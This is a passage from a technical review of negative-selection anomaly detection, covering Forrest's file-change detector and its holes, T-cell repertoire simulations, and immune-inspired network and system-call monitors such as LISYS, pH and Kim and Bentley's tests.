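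Forrest and colleagues note that an attacker could defeat the algorithm completely by building a virus entirely from the file's own strings in a different order, because no detector would match any of them. They thought this would be very difficult in practice, and suggested cutting the file into strings of a different length on each computer so that the attacker would have fewer strings common to all of them.

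A checksum is a much simpler way to check a file that should never change. It is a short number calculated from the whole file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. D'haeseleer and colleagues calculated that a 32-bit checksum misses about one random change in four billion. The 46 detectors take up 1,472 bits and miss at least one in ten such changes.

D'haeseleer and colleagues reply that a checksum is a special case of their method, with one self string (the whole file) and one detector (the stored number). With many detectors, a system can check a small part of the file, show where it changed, and divide the work among computers that don't communicate. Unlike a checksum, a detector set can also tolerate small changes. These advantages matter more when self varies, as it does in network traffic, where researchers later applied the method.

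### Holes

In the four-bit example, the surviving candidate, 1101, is the only one of the sixteen possible strings that matches no self string. It catches eight of the twelve non-self strings. The other four (0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010) are holes, which are non-self strings that no permitted detector can catch.

D'haeseleer and colleagues show how holes arise with two 16-bit self strings, s₁ and s₂, and r = 7. The self strings have the same six bits in the middle:

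| String | Places 1–4 | Places 5–10 | Places 11–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self string s₁ | 0000 | 010101 | 000000 |
| Self string s₂ | 1111 | 010101 | 111111 |
| Hole h₁ | 0000 | 010101 | 111111 |
| Hole h₂ | 1111 | 010101 | 000000 |

A detector for h₁ would have to agree with it in seven places in a row. Those seven must lie within either the first ten places, where h₁ is identical to s₁, or the last twelve, where it is identical to s₂, because a run extending past both ends of the six-place shared middle would take at least eight places. Every detector that matches h₁ therefore also matches self, and the program discards it. The same argument applies to h₂.

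D'haeseleer and colleagues prove that holes can also occur under any practical matching rule in which every detector matches the same number of strings. They choose a string outside self and, for each detector that matches it, add to self another string that the detector matches. Every detector for the chosen string is then discarded because it matches self.

In an earlier paper, *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection*, D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman counted the holes for files of random strings. They used a "greedy" algorithm that places detectors as far apart as possible, and recorded how many it needed to catch 90% of non-self strings. These were the results for 250 self strings of 32 bits:

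| r | Detectors needed for 90% detection | Holes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 313 | 2,649 |
| 10 | 153 | 24,911 |
| 9 | 76 | 2,150,714 |
| 8 | Not achievable | About 518 million |

Reducing r makes each detector match more strings, so the program needs fewer detectors. But each self string also rules out more detectors, which creates more holes. At r = 8, holes make up about 12% of all possible strings, so even a complete set of detectors misses more than 10%. The formula that gave 46 detectors doesn't account for holes because it has no term for the self strings. To keep holes rare, D'haeseleer and colleagues recommend choosing r so that 2^r is at least the number of self strings.

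Adding computers doesn't reduce the number of holes if every computer uses the same matching rule, because the holes depend only on the rule and on self. An attacker who had a copy of the file and knew the rule could find the holes. Even an attacker who didn't look for them might benefit, because holes tend to be close to self strings. D'haeseleer and colleagues note that pieces of a virus are more likely than random strings to fall into them.

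They suggest two remedies. One is to use detectors with different values of r, so that more specific detectors can fill the gaps between the general ones. The other is to rearrange the bits of every string in a different order on each computer before matching, which gives each computer different holes.

Whether holes are a fault depends on what self is. If self is a fixed file, every new string is a change worth reporting, so holes are a fault. But if self is a sample of normal behaviour, some normal strings will be missing from it, and a detector that matches one of them will cause a false alarm. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert argue in *Generalization Regions in Hamming Negative Selection* that holes are necessary for this reason. Ideally, the holes would be exactly the normal strings missing from the sample.

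Stibor and colleagues tested where holes occur by generating 1,000 points inside an ellipse and writing each as a 16-bit string, eight bits for each coordinate. Detectors that matched fewer than eight bits left holes outside the ellipse or left hardly any. From 8 to 11 bits, the holes lay inside the ellipse, as they should, and 10 bits gave the best result. Above 11 bits, the detectors covered parts of the ellipse, so they would have flagged normal points. Stibor and colleagues attribute the change at eight bits to the coding, because a detector that matches fewer bits can't capture a whole coordinate.

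This is a problem for the second remedy. In another study, Stibor, Timmis and Eckert found that rearranging the bits at random breaks up the regions that self occupies and creates holes where no self should be. That may not matter for a file that never changes, but when self is a sample of normal behaviour, the holes no longer keep detectors from flagging normal strings missing from the sample.

### Classifying without generating detectors

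The main limitation Forrest and colleagues acknowledged was the exponential number of candidates. D'haeseleer and colleagues made the first large improvement with an algorithm that constructs valid r-contiguous detectors directly. For every possible run of r bits, it counts the ways to complete the string without matching self, then uses those counts to pick detectors. Its running time grows linearly with the size of self, but still exponentially with r.

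This algorithm could protect a 3.2-megabyte copy of the text editor Emacs, which had about a million strings. Between 30,000 and 120,000 detectors, depending on r, were enough to catch half of the non-self strings tested. Adding detectors lowered the miss rate until it levelled off above zero because of the holes.

*Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection* (Elberfeld and Textor, 2009) showed how to avoid the exponential running time by building a compressed description of all permitted detectors. This takes polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result disproved earlier claims that generating r-contiguous detectors was NP-hard, which would have put it among problems with no known fast solution.

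The approach is easiest to see with a simpler kind of detector, the r-chunk detector, which *A Formal Framework for Positive and Negative Detection Schemes* (Esponda, Forrest and Helman, 2004) introduced. An r-chunk detector is a block of r symbols at a fixed position, and it matches any string that has that block there. The permitted detectors are the blocks that never occur at that position in self. To check whether any of them matches a new string, a program can list the blocks that occur at each position in self and look for a block in the string that isn't listed for its position, without generating any detectors.

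In the four-bit example, no self string ends in 10, so this method flags 0010, 0110 and 1010, which are three of the four holes. An r-contiguous detector can't catch them because it has to be a complete string, and every four-bit string that ends in 10 also matches self at another position. This method still misses 1000, because the self string 1011 begins with 10 and the self string 0000 has 00 in both of the remaining positions.

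In *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, Elberfeld and Textor (2011) covered both kinds of detector with an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and ends in a state meaning "normal" or "anomalous". It classifies every string as the complete detector set would. Building it takes time proportional to N_S · l · r · m, and classifying a string takes time proportional to l. For the 128-string file, that product is about 66,000. The original method needed 34,915 candidates and up to 4.5 million comparisons, since the program might have to compare each candidate with all 128 self strings.

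The shortcut works better for some kinds of detector than for others. In *Negative Selection Algorithms Without Generating Detectors*, Liśkiewicz and Textor (2010) proved that a program can efficiently imitate a complete set of detectors if and only if it can efficiently solve a related yes-or-no problem. They also showed how to imitate a set with a limited number of detectors, which can be harder to compute.

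These methods avoid the computation spent searching for detectors and the misses that come from having too few of them. Holes remain, because even the complete set of permitted detectors can't match them. The choice of string length and r matters as much as before, and so does the difference between an attacker's change and a random one. The methods also give up the advantage that Forrest and colleagues valued most, because computers that use the complete set for the same file and rule all miss exactly the same changes.

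With a complete set of detectors, negative selection is also equivalent to modelling self directly. Textor, in *Negative Selection Algorithms*, scores a string by the number of permitted detectors that match it, which lets the user choose a threshold. Schröder, Wortel and Textor (2023), in *Implementing Immune Repertoire Models Using Weighted Finite State Machines*, compare this score with the number of matching detectors that also match self. Under the common matching rules, every string matches the same total number of possible detectors, so the two scores add up to a constant. In the four-bit example, that constant is eight. The changed string 1001 matches one permitted detector and seven that match self, while an original self string matches no permitted detectors and eight that match self. Ranking strings by either score gives the same result, so storing the complement of self does not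 improve novelty detection. A random sample of detectors can give different results, but only because it is incomplete.

Evidence on the faster methods' performance is mixed. *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data* (Textor, 2012) tested them on 14 real-world data sets and found that they performed slightly better on average than three other types of method, including one based on the frequencies of short sequences. The study predates modern neural networks, and Schröder and colleagues don't expect negative selection to compete with current methods on sequence data any time soon.

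Schröder and colleagues also found that the standard algorithm can get worse with more training data. In one test, normal strings were mostly zeros and anomalous strings mostly ones, but random changes meant that any string could occasionally appear in either group. Small training samples gave reasonable results. Larger samples were more likely to include a normal string that looked anomalous, and one such string eliminates every detector that matches it. Counting how often each pattern occurred solved the problem because a single odd example then had little effect. Unlike a clean file, a large record of ordinary behaviour almost certainly contains such examples.

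## A simulated T cell repertoire that tells languages apart

The 1994 algorithm had access to every string in the file it protected, but a T cell is exposed to only part of self in the thymus. If similar peptides bind the same receptors, though, removing T cells that react to a peptide displayed in the thymus may also remove some that would react to peptides not displayed there. Wortel and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a repertoire selected on a sample of self would react less to the rest of self than to foreign material.

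They call this difference in reaction "discrimination", as distinct from "tolerance", which means having few T cells that react to self. A repertoire that has lost nearly all its T cells is tolerant but can't discriminate, because it doesn't react to germs either. Discrimination is still possible with many self-reactive cells if even more cells react to foreign peptides.

### English and Xhosa

Wortel and colleagues began with languages because other algorithms can already identify a language from examples. Self was English, from *Moby-Dick*, and non-self was Xhosa, a South African language. They cut the texts into strings of six characters, using the 26 letters and an underscore for spaces and punctuation. Each simulated T cell had a six-character motif, and the starting repertoire contained all 387 million possible motifs. A T cell reacted to a string if its motif and the string had the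 same characters in at least t consecutive positions. This is the contiguous matching rule of the 1994 algorithm, with t in place of r.

They simulated negative selection by deleting every motif that reacted to any string in a training set of fewer than 1,000 English strings. About 500 such strings fill a page. They then counted how many of the remaining motifs reacted to each of 50 Xhosa strings and 50 English strings from outside the training set.

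With t = 3, more motifs reacted to Xhosa than to the unseen English. Most of the ten strings with the most reacting motifs were Xhosa, whereas a repertoire that couldn't discriminate would average five. So the repertoire had generalised, although many motifs still reacted to unseen English. The test does not show how well such a detector would work as a monitor, because half of the test strings were foreign and the measure covers only the ten highest-scoring strings.

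### Why cross-reactivity has to be moderate

A 2020 article from Radboudumc, the Dutch medical centre where Wortel worked, explains the effect with the French words *chèvre* (goat) and *fièvre* (fever). They share their last four letters, so some T cells that react to one also react to the other. A thymus that displays only *chèvre* therefore removes some of the T cells that react to *fièvre*. The Xhosa word *indoda* (man) has no letter in the same place as *chèvre*.

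The size of this effect depends on t. Under the model's matching rule, and ignoring accents, selection on *chevre* alone has these effects:

| t | Motifs that react to any one string | Share of *fievre* motifs deleted | Share of *indoda* motifs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5 million | 70% | 17% |
| 3 | 76,545 | 50% | 0.003% |
| 6 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

At t = 6, each training string deletes only the motif identical to it, so selection has no effect on unseen strings. At t = 1, a motif survives only if no training string has the same character in the same position. A few hundred English strings contain nearly every letter in every position, and in the simulation they often deleted the whole repertoire. At t = 3, selection on one French word deletes half the motifs for a similar French word and almost none for the Xhosa word.

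Every motif in the model is equally cross-reactive, but real receptors vary in how many peptides they bind. *Is the exquisite specificity of lymphocytes generated by thymic selection* models this variation and finds that negative selection favours more specific receptors, because a receptor that binds many peptides is more likely to meet one of them in the thymus. The thymus may therefore correct some excess cross-reactivity by itself.

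Moderate cross-reactivity helps only if strings from the same language resemble one another. To measure this, Wortel and colleagues counted two strings as neighbours if at least five in every million motifs in the starting repertoire reacted to both. They then calculated concordance, the proportion of a string's neighbours that come from the same language, averaged over all strings. Concordance was 0.81 for English and Xhosa, and 0.5, as expected by chance, when they divided English strings into two groups at random.

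In repeat tests with other languages, concordance predicted discrimination almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.987. The model could not distinguish *Moby-Dick* from the Bible because both were in English.

### Human peptides and viral peptides

To model the immune system, Wortel and colleagues replaced the letters with the twenty amino acids. They used positions 3 to 8 of each nine-amino-acid peptide, which matter most for binding to the receptor. With t = 4, each receptor reacted to about one peptide in 55,000, reasonably close to the experimental estimate of one in 30,000. The foreign peptides came from eight pathogens, including HIV, Ebola virus and the malaria parasite.

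The concordances were barely higher than for two random samples of human peptides, and much lower than for modern and medieval English. Most HIV peptides had many human neighbours and none from HIV, partly because HIV has far fewer proteins than humans do. Discrimination was also weak. After selection on random human peptides, HIV peptides were only slightly over-represented among the peptides that the most receptors reacted to, even when the training set was large. The other pathogens gave similar results. Setting t = 3 made the results worse, because each receptor then reacted to about one peptide in 2,000 and large training sets left few receptors.

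Radboudumc's explanation is that a protein's sequence may depend more on its function than on its species. A human kinase (a type of enzyme) may look more like a viral kinase than like a human protein with a different function. The simulated T cells generalised from the peptides they were exposed to, but to viral peptides as much as to human ones.

Mayer, Russo and colleagues (2022) support this with a statistical model of the nine-amino-acid sequences in human and viral proteins, in *How different are self and nonself?* On average, a single peptide provided only about 0.2 bits of evidence about which group it came from, equivalent to odds of about 1.15 to 1. T cells can still tell the groups apart because self is a fixed list of about ten million sequences out of some 500 billion, so they can target sequences that aren't on it. In most machine learning, memorising the training examples in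 this way would be a fault called overfitting.

However, more than 1% of the viral peptides were one amino acid away from a human peptide, and about 0.1% were identical to one. Mora and Walczak argue that viruses should evolve to resemble their hosts, which would make any general rule for recognising them useless. But Mayer and colleagues found only slightly more identical peptides than their model predicted without such mimicry, so mimicry isn't needed to explain most of the resemblance.

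If foreign peptides are concentrated near self, T cells should be good at recognising peptides that are close to self. The published version of the same study, *How Different are Self and Nonself?* (Tiffeau-Mayer, Levine and colleagues, 2026), predicts that T cells are most sensitive to peptides one or two amino acids away from self. This would explain why they can recognise tumour peptides that differ from normal ones by a single mutation. In a database of tested peptides, Mayer and colleagues found that foreign peptides one or two amino acids from self were more likely to provoke a response than more distant ones, though the database reflects which peptides researchers chose to test.

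*Self-mediated positive selection of T cells sets an obstacle* gives another reason T cells may respond poorly to very unfamiliar peptides. T cells whose receptors recognise sequences unlike anything in self may die during positive selection, before negative selection begins. The simulation by Wortel and colleagues leaves out positive selection. If this explanation is right, the immune system may be weakest against the most novel targets, which would make it a less encouraging model for novelty detection than it seems.

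### Choosing the training examples

Wortel and colleagues found that discrimination improved when they chose the training peptides carefully rather than at random. A random sample contains too many human peptides from groups of close neighbours, and displaying several from the same group mostly deletes the same receptors again. It also misses many peptides that have few neighbours, and T cells that react to these will probably escape deletion unless the thymus displays those very peptides.

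An optimisation method found training sets that deleted as many different self-reactive receptors as possible. These sets contained more peptides with rare amino acids, and such peptides tend to have fewer neighbours. Simply favouring these peptides when sampling also improved discrimination for every pathogen tested.

Wortel and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial, but it depended on specific receptors and disappeared at t = 3. Mora and Walczak estimate that avoiding redundant peptides could roughly halve the number a T cell has to test, but they consider even that too many for its time in the thymus.

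Favouring rare amino acids worked even when the "foreign" peptides were a random sample of human ones that the researchers had set aside, and so followed the same rules as the self peptides. A likely explanation is that this bias makes the thymus display many of the isolated self peptides, so most of those it leaves out have close neighbours that it does display. The group labelled foreign still contains isolated peptides, and the receptors for those survive.

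A later model suggests that random sampling can work well if the aim is tolerance. *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling* (Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) used gene activity to estimate how common each of about 426,000 human peptides is in the thymus and in 29 other tissues. In the model, meeting a random 10% of self peptides was enough for T cells to avoid reacting to 90% of self outside the thymus, with common peptides counting for more.

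One reason is that peptides common in the thymus are usually common elsewhere too, with a correlation of 0.76. Another is that human peptides are tightly clustered. A receptor that best fits one human peptide also binds 44 others on average, compared with 12 if the peptides were scattered at random. If a T cell with 45 self targets tests a random tenth of self, its chance of missing all of them is 0.9⁴⁵, or less than 1%. But half of these receptors have 25 targets or fewer, and with 25 the chance of missing them all is about 7%.

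This is consistent with the weak discrimination that Wortel and colleagues found with random training peptides. The 90% figure measures how well self is protected, and selection that protects self may also remove receptors for the many viral peptides that resemble self.

### Conditions for a benign-only detector

These simulations suggest that negative selection can generalise only if an unseen normal item shares more detectors with the training sample than an abnormal item does. This depends on the matching rule, and more training data can't make up for a rule that can't distinguish the two. A rule that requires three matching letters in a row can separate English from Xhosa, but it would probably miss a jailbreak written in ordinary English, which contains much the same letter sequences as a harmless request. A jailbreak detector would need to compare some other property of the text.

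The normal sample also has to be varied. A million nearly identical requests would teach a detector little more than a few of them would, while leaving out a small group of unusual but legitimate users could cause false alarms for that whole group. This is in tension with the finding by Meyer and colleagues that a sample works well when it reflects how common each item will be in use. Matching ordinary traffic keeps the total number of false alarms low, while adding extra rare examples protects users from false alarms more evenly.

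Adding rare examples could reduce the detection rate as well as the false-alarm rate. Schröder and colleagues showed that a single normal string that looks anomalous can eliminate every detector that matches it, and deliberately collecting unusual normal examples makes such strings more likely.

### Experimental evidence since 2020

Wortel and colleagues wrote that the best test would be to give animals one of two sets of thymic peptides, one more redundant than the other, and check whether the less redundant set leads to better discrimination. Researchers had already bred mice with a single peptide in the thymus, but they couldn't yet control a whole set. No one appears to have published such an experiment since.

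A weaker test would check whether the peptides the thymus displays are less redundant than a random sample of self peptides. One of the few relevant data sets available in 2020 listed 842 peptides from the human thymus, but only a small percentage of the cells sampled were epithelial cells, which are thought to carry out most negative selection. Direct measurements from the medulla's epithelial cells are still scarce, according to *Aire and Fezf2 Shape the Medullary Thymic Epithelial Cell Immunopeptidome* (Passos, Faça and colleagues, 2026).

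Meyer and colleagues' model has some indirect support. An earlier version of their study, *Sparse, random sampling is sufficient for central tolerance*, reports that data agreed with two of its predictions: that a T cell needs to meet only 200–250 peptide-displaying cells, and that peptides missing from the thymus are linked to autoimmunity in particular tissues. But gene activity is an uncertain guide to which peptides T cells meet. Passos and colleagues note that it typically explains only 30–60% of the variation in protein levels, and that cells display peptides from only some of their proteins.

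Studies of receptor sequences disagree about how clearly selection changes the repertoire. *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development* is the mouse study whose classifiers could not tell dying T cells from mature ones, though they did better with groups of at least a few dozen receptors. *Comprehensive analysis of αβT-cell receptor repertoires reveals signatures of thymic selection* found sequence patterns that became rarer during selection and linked some to negative selection. Such patterns would show that deletion changes the repertoire, but not that it protects peptides the thymus never displayed from attack by T cells.

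### Other explanations of discrimination

T cells might also discriminate collectively, if a response needs a quorum of cells that react to the same peptide. Mora and Walczak compare this to a jury whose majority verdict is more reliable than any one juror's. Laboratory experiments support the idea that T cells sense how many others are active, and *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire* cites an estimated minimum of 30 activated cells. A quorum works only if deletion leaves fewer cells for most self peptides than for foreign ones, but it doesn't require self and foreign peptides to follow different rules.

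Regulatory T cells could have a similar effect. *Robust and Accurate Discrimination of Self/Non-Self Antigen Presentations* models how they suppress other T cells and finds that T cells can distinguish self from foreign peptides even when their receptors bind both with largely overlapping strengths.

Mora and Walczak also propose that T cells respond mainly to change. A new peptide would activate both a response and its suppression, but the suppression would develop more slowly and eventually cancel the response to any peptide that persisted. Self peptides are always present, so T cells would ignore them without recognising a pattern in their sequences. Long-lasting infections are hard to explain this way. Cytomegalovirus can persist for years without symptoms, yet the share of T cells that respond to it keeps growing.

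## Immune-style monitors for computer networks and programs

The 1994 algorithm protected files that should never change. A computer network has no fixed self, because people install new programs and connect to new places every day. Around 1999, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest of the University of New Mexico built a network monitor called LISYS that combines negative selection with several other mechanisms from the immune system. Most of these mechanisms are meant to reduce false alarms.

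### How LISYS works

In Hofmeyr and Forrest's *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, self is the set of connections that normally occur on a local network. To open a connection, a computer sends a packet that contains its own address, the other computer's address and a number for the service it wants, such as email. The paper's system, LISYS, compresses this information into 49 bits. One of the computers is always inside the network, so its address needs only 8 bits. The other address takes 32 bits, the service takes 8, and the last bit records whether the connection is incoming or outgoing. LISYS ignores everything the computers send afterwards.

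Each computer on the network has 100 detectors, which are random 49-bit strings. Under the 1994 matching rule, a detector matches a connection if the two strings agree in at least 12 consecutive positions. LISYS tests new detectors on live traffic for four days, instead of comparing them with a stored copy of self, and replaces any that match a connection in that time. An attack under way during those four days would eliminate the detectors that could catch it, so the method relies on attacks being rare compared with normal traffic.

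A detector that survives raises an alarm only after ten matches, and its match count falls by about one a day. The alarm goes to a human operator, who has a day to confirm that the connection is part of an attack. This confirmation is an artificial form of costimulation, the second signal that a T cell needs. LISYS replaces the detector if the operator does nothing. If the operator confirms the alarm, the detector can become a memory detector, which LISYS keeps indefinitely and which needs only one match to raise an alarm. LISYS replaces ordinary detectors after two weeks on average.

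The detectors therefore identify unfamiliar connections, and a human operator decides which of them are harmful. Hofmeyr and Forrest hoped to eventually replace the operator with automatic signs of damage, such as a drop in the network's performance.

They measured the effect of each mechanism in simulations:

| Mechanism | Effect |
|---|---|
| Testing new detectors for four days instead of half a day | False alarms fell from 15 a day to 1.7 |
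| Requiring ten matches instead of one | False alarms fell by a factor of nearly ten |
| Deleting detectors whose alarms the operator doesn't confirm | False alarms fell by a factor of three |
| Keeping memory detectors | LISYS caught 25% of 1,000 unusual connections at first and 75% of them 20 days later |

LISYS regularly replaces its detectors, which lets it adapt when normal traffic changes. Replacement also moves the gaps in coverage, so an attacker who finds one can't rely on it for long. Without replacement, the memory detectors brought no improvement.

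Requiring ten matches works because an attack usually makes many similar connections in a short time, while harmless unusual connections tend to be scattered. Hofmeyr and Forrest acknowledge that a patient attacker who makes few connections might never reach the threshold. To catch attacks that come from many places at once, LISYS temporarily lowers the threshold on a computer when several of its detectors start finding matches. In a simulated attack of this kind, detection improved up to tenfold.

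### Tests on three networks

Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days on a network of 50 computers in their department. They removed about a third of them, mostly traffic to web and file servers, because these accept connections from anywhere and have no stable pattern. The remaining 3,900 distinct connections served as self. The recordings also contained seven real intrusions. Most were probes for weak points, but at least one had compromised a computer.

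In simulation, LISYS detected all seven intrusions and raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. At 25,000 connections a day, that is about one false alarm for every 14,000 connections, a rate low enough to be useful even though intrusions are rare.

The simulation probably made this result look better than it would have been on the live network. To simulate more than 50 days, Hofmeyr and Forrest drew normal connections at random according to how often each had occurred. Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, point out that harmless but unusual connections can also come in bursts. Random drawing breaks up these bursts, so fewer detectors reach ten matches.

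Two later studies used normal traffic in its original order. Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman's *Revisiting LISYS* (2002) tested a simplified version of LISYS, without costimulation or memory, on two weeks of traffic from six computers. It detected two of the five attacks in one group: a denial-of-service attack and an attack on a file server. It also clearly detected a full port scan, which tries one service after another on a computer, but detected nothing unusual in the first half of a sequence of two other scans.

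The 2003 study tested full LISYS on 62 days of traffic from 17 machines, with five attacks added after day 40. Over 120 simulated runs, LISYS flagged an average of 61.4% of the attack packets and raised 4.1 false alarms a day. This network had only about 6,700 packets a day, so the rate was about one false alarm per 1,600 packets. Detection varied by attack:

| Attack | Attack packets | Runs that flagged at least one packet |
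|---|---|---|
| Attack on a file server | 576 | 109 of 120 |
| Denial of service | 284 | 119 of 120 |
| Probe of remote-login services | 56 | 83 of 120 |
| Probe of rarely used services | 27 | 99 of 120 |
| Attack on the firewall | 12 | 1 of 120 |

These results may also be optimistic. After trial runs on part of the same data, Glickman and colleagues raised the number of matches required from 10 to 100 and the testing period for new detectors from 4 days to 20. They note that the adjustments were small but that a stricter test would have kept the tuning data separate.

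### How much negative selection contributed

Glickman and colleagues also compared LISYS with a much simpler monitor that models self directly. The simpler monitor stored all 860 distinct connections from the first 30 days and flagged any connection not on that list. It caught 97.7% of the attack packets but raised about 102 false alarms a day.

They then added some of LISYS's mechanisms to the list. Costimulation, which here meant adding a connection to the list a day after it caused a false alarm, reduced false alarms without lowering detection. Treating near matches as normal brought false alarms down to about 20 a day, while the list still caught 80–98% of attack packets. The improved list would be better than LISYS for an operator who could tolerate 20 false alarms a day, but LISYS was better for one who wanted fewer than ten.

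Glickman and colleagues also tested LISYS with some of its mechanisms removed. Removing memory detectors made no significant difference, probably because the attacks came only a day apart and the detectors that had matched one attack were still close to their thresholds at the next. Giving every computer the same encoding of connections didn't change average performance either, though results varied more from run to run. When they also stopped replacing detectors, LISYS performed only slightly better than the improved list.

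They attribute the remaining difference to negative detection. In LISYS, each detector keeps its own count of matches, so a series of similar connections triggers an alarm sooner than a series of unrelated ones, whereas the list had only one count for all unfamiliar connections. This advantage comes from how LISYS counts matches, and it might not help on other networks. Most of the reduction in false alarms came from mechanisms that work without negative selection. This fits the later finding that a complete set of negative detectors is equivalent to a model of self.

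Negative detectors have the practical advantage that computers can share the work without communicating. If each computer instead stored part of a list of normal connections, it would have to check with the others before deciding that a connection was new.

### Kim and Bentley's scaling test

LISYS examines only which computer connects to which, and for what service. Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001), objected that these details can't reveal an attack carried out within an ordinary-looking connection, such as unauthorised access from another machine. They described each connection by 33 fields, including the number of packets, the duration and any errors in opening the connection. They divided the range of each numerical field into intervals, so a connection became a string of 33 symbols from an alphabet of ten.

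Kim and Bentley took their data from a public collection of network traffic. One recording contained 15–20 minutes of normal traffic, and four others came from periods with simulated attacks, such as password guessing and scanning. They sorted the normal connections into 13 types and tested negative selection on one of them, connections to outside mail servers. They used 154 connections to make detectors and kept 38 to measure false alarms.

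At first, a detector had to match a connection in four consecutive fields to flag it. The 1994 formulas predicted that 955 candidates would yield 535 detectors, enough to catch 80% of non-self, but the program didn't find a single valid detector in a day. When the requirement was raised to nine fields, about one candidate in three survived, and producing each valid detector took about 70 seconds on a 400 MHz computer. After 20 hours, the program had 1,000 detectors. They flagged 14–16% of the connections recorded during the four attacks and about 13% of the unseen normal connections.

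Kim and Bentley calculated that detecting 80% of non-self would take about 644 million detectors and 1,429 years of computing. This seems to be an arithmetical error, because the 1994 formula gives about 71 million detectors for these settings, which would take roughly 160 years. The task would still have been impossible if the formula applied. However, the formula assumes random strings and fitted this experiment poorly. It predicted that 1,000 detectors would match about 0.002% of random strings, but they matched 2.3%.

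The results suggest that computing time wasn't the only problem. Going from 100 detectors to 1,000 raised the share of attack-period connections flagged from about 10% to 15%, but also raised false alarms from 8% to 13%. The faster algorithms that Elberfeld and Textor published later would remove most of the computing time but not the false alarms, because the complete set of detectors includes the ones that caused them. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, since 13% of 38 connections is only about five. The measured detection rate may also be too low if the recordings from the attack periods included ordinary connections.

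Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection works better as a filter for invalid detectors than as a generator of competent ones. They proposed using it alongside clonal selection, in which a program copies the detectors that perform well, with small random changes. Negative selection would then discard any copies that match self. *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (Kim, Bentley and colleagues, 2008) describes a later system that did this. Deleting memory detectors that reacted to new normal traffic greatly reduced the system's false alarms, but the tests used only small data sets.

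### The reply from the LISYS group

Balthrop and colleagues replied that Kim and Bentley had tested only one encoding with two settings, too little to support a conclusion about negative selection in general. With ten symbols, requiring one more matching field cuts the number of strings a detector matches by a factor of about ten, so moving from four fields to nine cut it by a factor of about 100,000. In LISYS's binary encoding, requiring one more bit only halves the number. Balthrop and colleagues also thought such a short recording was inadequate for learning normal behaviour. On their own network, 1,000–2,000 detectors came close to the greatest coverage their matching rule could achieve.

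Kim and colleagues answered that they had raised the setting gradually from four until the program could produce a detector in a reasonable time. They said they needed the larger alphabet because they were recording many more properties of each connection. But they accepted that the problem might lie in the encoding and the matching rule, not in negative selection itself.

Both sides were partly right. LISYS is manageable largely because it measures so little. Balthrop and colleagues cite an informal survey suggesting that even a perfect monitor of connection openings would detect at most about 40% of the common kinds of attack. To detect the rest, a monitor has to measure more. Its detectors then either become more specific, so that many more are needed, or stay general and react to normal traffic. Kim and Bentley also pointed out that matching consecutive fields makes little sense when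 the important relationship is between two fields far apart in the string. *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space* went further and argued that computer scientists had copied the immune mechanism too naively for it to be useful in detecting network intrusions.

### Recording what programs normally do

Forrest's group had already tried a more direct approach in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). Programs use system calls to request operations from the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. The group recorded short sequences of these calls during normal runs and treated any unseen sequence as abnormal. The method uses the immune system's idea of self, but not random detectors or negative selection.

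*Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) describes a version of the monitor that uses sequences of six system calls. Each program has its own database of normal sequences, and the monitor ignores the details of a call, such as which file the program opens. It counts the unfamiliar sequences among the last 20 calls to find bursts of odd behaviour.

The group built databases for three Unix programs, which handled email, file transfers and printing. When they compared a database with the normal behaviour of a different program, 40–80% of the sequences were not in the database. For several common intrusions into the three programs, the figure was generally 1–20%. Attacked programs still behaved mostly as normal, but the intrusions were clearly detectable. These were preliminary results from a small set of attacks, and the 1997 account gives no false-alarm rate.

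The approach suits programs such as a mail server because they do a limited number of things and their code rarely changes. The database still has to include unusual but legitimate uses, so Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both by deliberately running a program in as many normal ways as possible and by recording it in everyday use. Critics have complained of too many false alarms, and an attacker can evade the monitor by making an attack resemble normal sequences.

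Somayaji later built pH, a system that made false alarms less disruptive. *Computation in the Wild* (Forrest, Balthrop and colleagues, 2002) reports that pH delays a program's system calls in proportion to the number of recent anomalies. A few unfamiliar sequences cause a delay too short for the user to notice, while many slow the program so much that it effectively stops. This can interrupt an intrusion before it succeeds, without waiting for a person to judge whether the behaviour is harmful.

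### Why networks seldom used anomaly detectors

Most commercial intrusion-detection systems in the 2000s searched for known attacks because, according to Kim and colleagues, this method raised very few false alarms. Anomaly detectors raised many false alarms, mainly because legitimate network use keeps changing.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning was common in research on network intrusion but rare in practice. They argued that learning methods are better at recognising things that resemble their training examples than at finding things that don't. Network traffic is also so varied that unusual events are common and usually harmless. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and an alarm that only reports unusual traffic leaves the analyst to work out what happened and whether it matters. Researchers also had little realistic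 public data for testing their detectors.

Anomaly detection has since become a commercial product. Darktrace, a British company founded in 2013, sold a monitor called the Enterprise Immune System that learned a network's normal activity. Sales don't show how many new attacks such products catch or how many false alarms they raise. Better software may make alarms easier to investigate, but most unusual traffic is still harmless.

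## Spherical detectors in high-dimensional data

Kim and Bentley had to divide each numerical field into intervals before their detectors could match it. Real-valued negative selection avoids this step by treating an item with n measurements as a point in n-dimensional space. Its detectors are spheres placed where no normal point lies. The method works reasonably well with four measurements per item, but it missed nearly every attack in its best-known test, which used 41. Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the reasons for this failure matter for language models too.

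### Placing the spheres

The program first rescales every measurement to run from 0 to 1, so all the data fit inside a cube with sides of length 1. A detector is a sphere with a centre and a radius, and it flags any item that falls inside.

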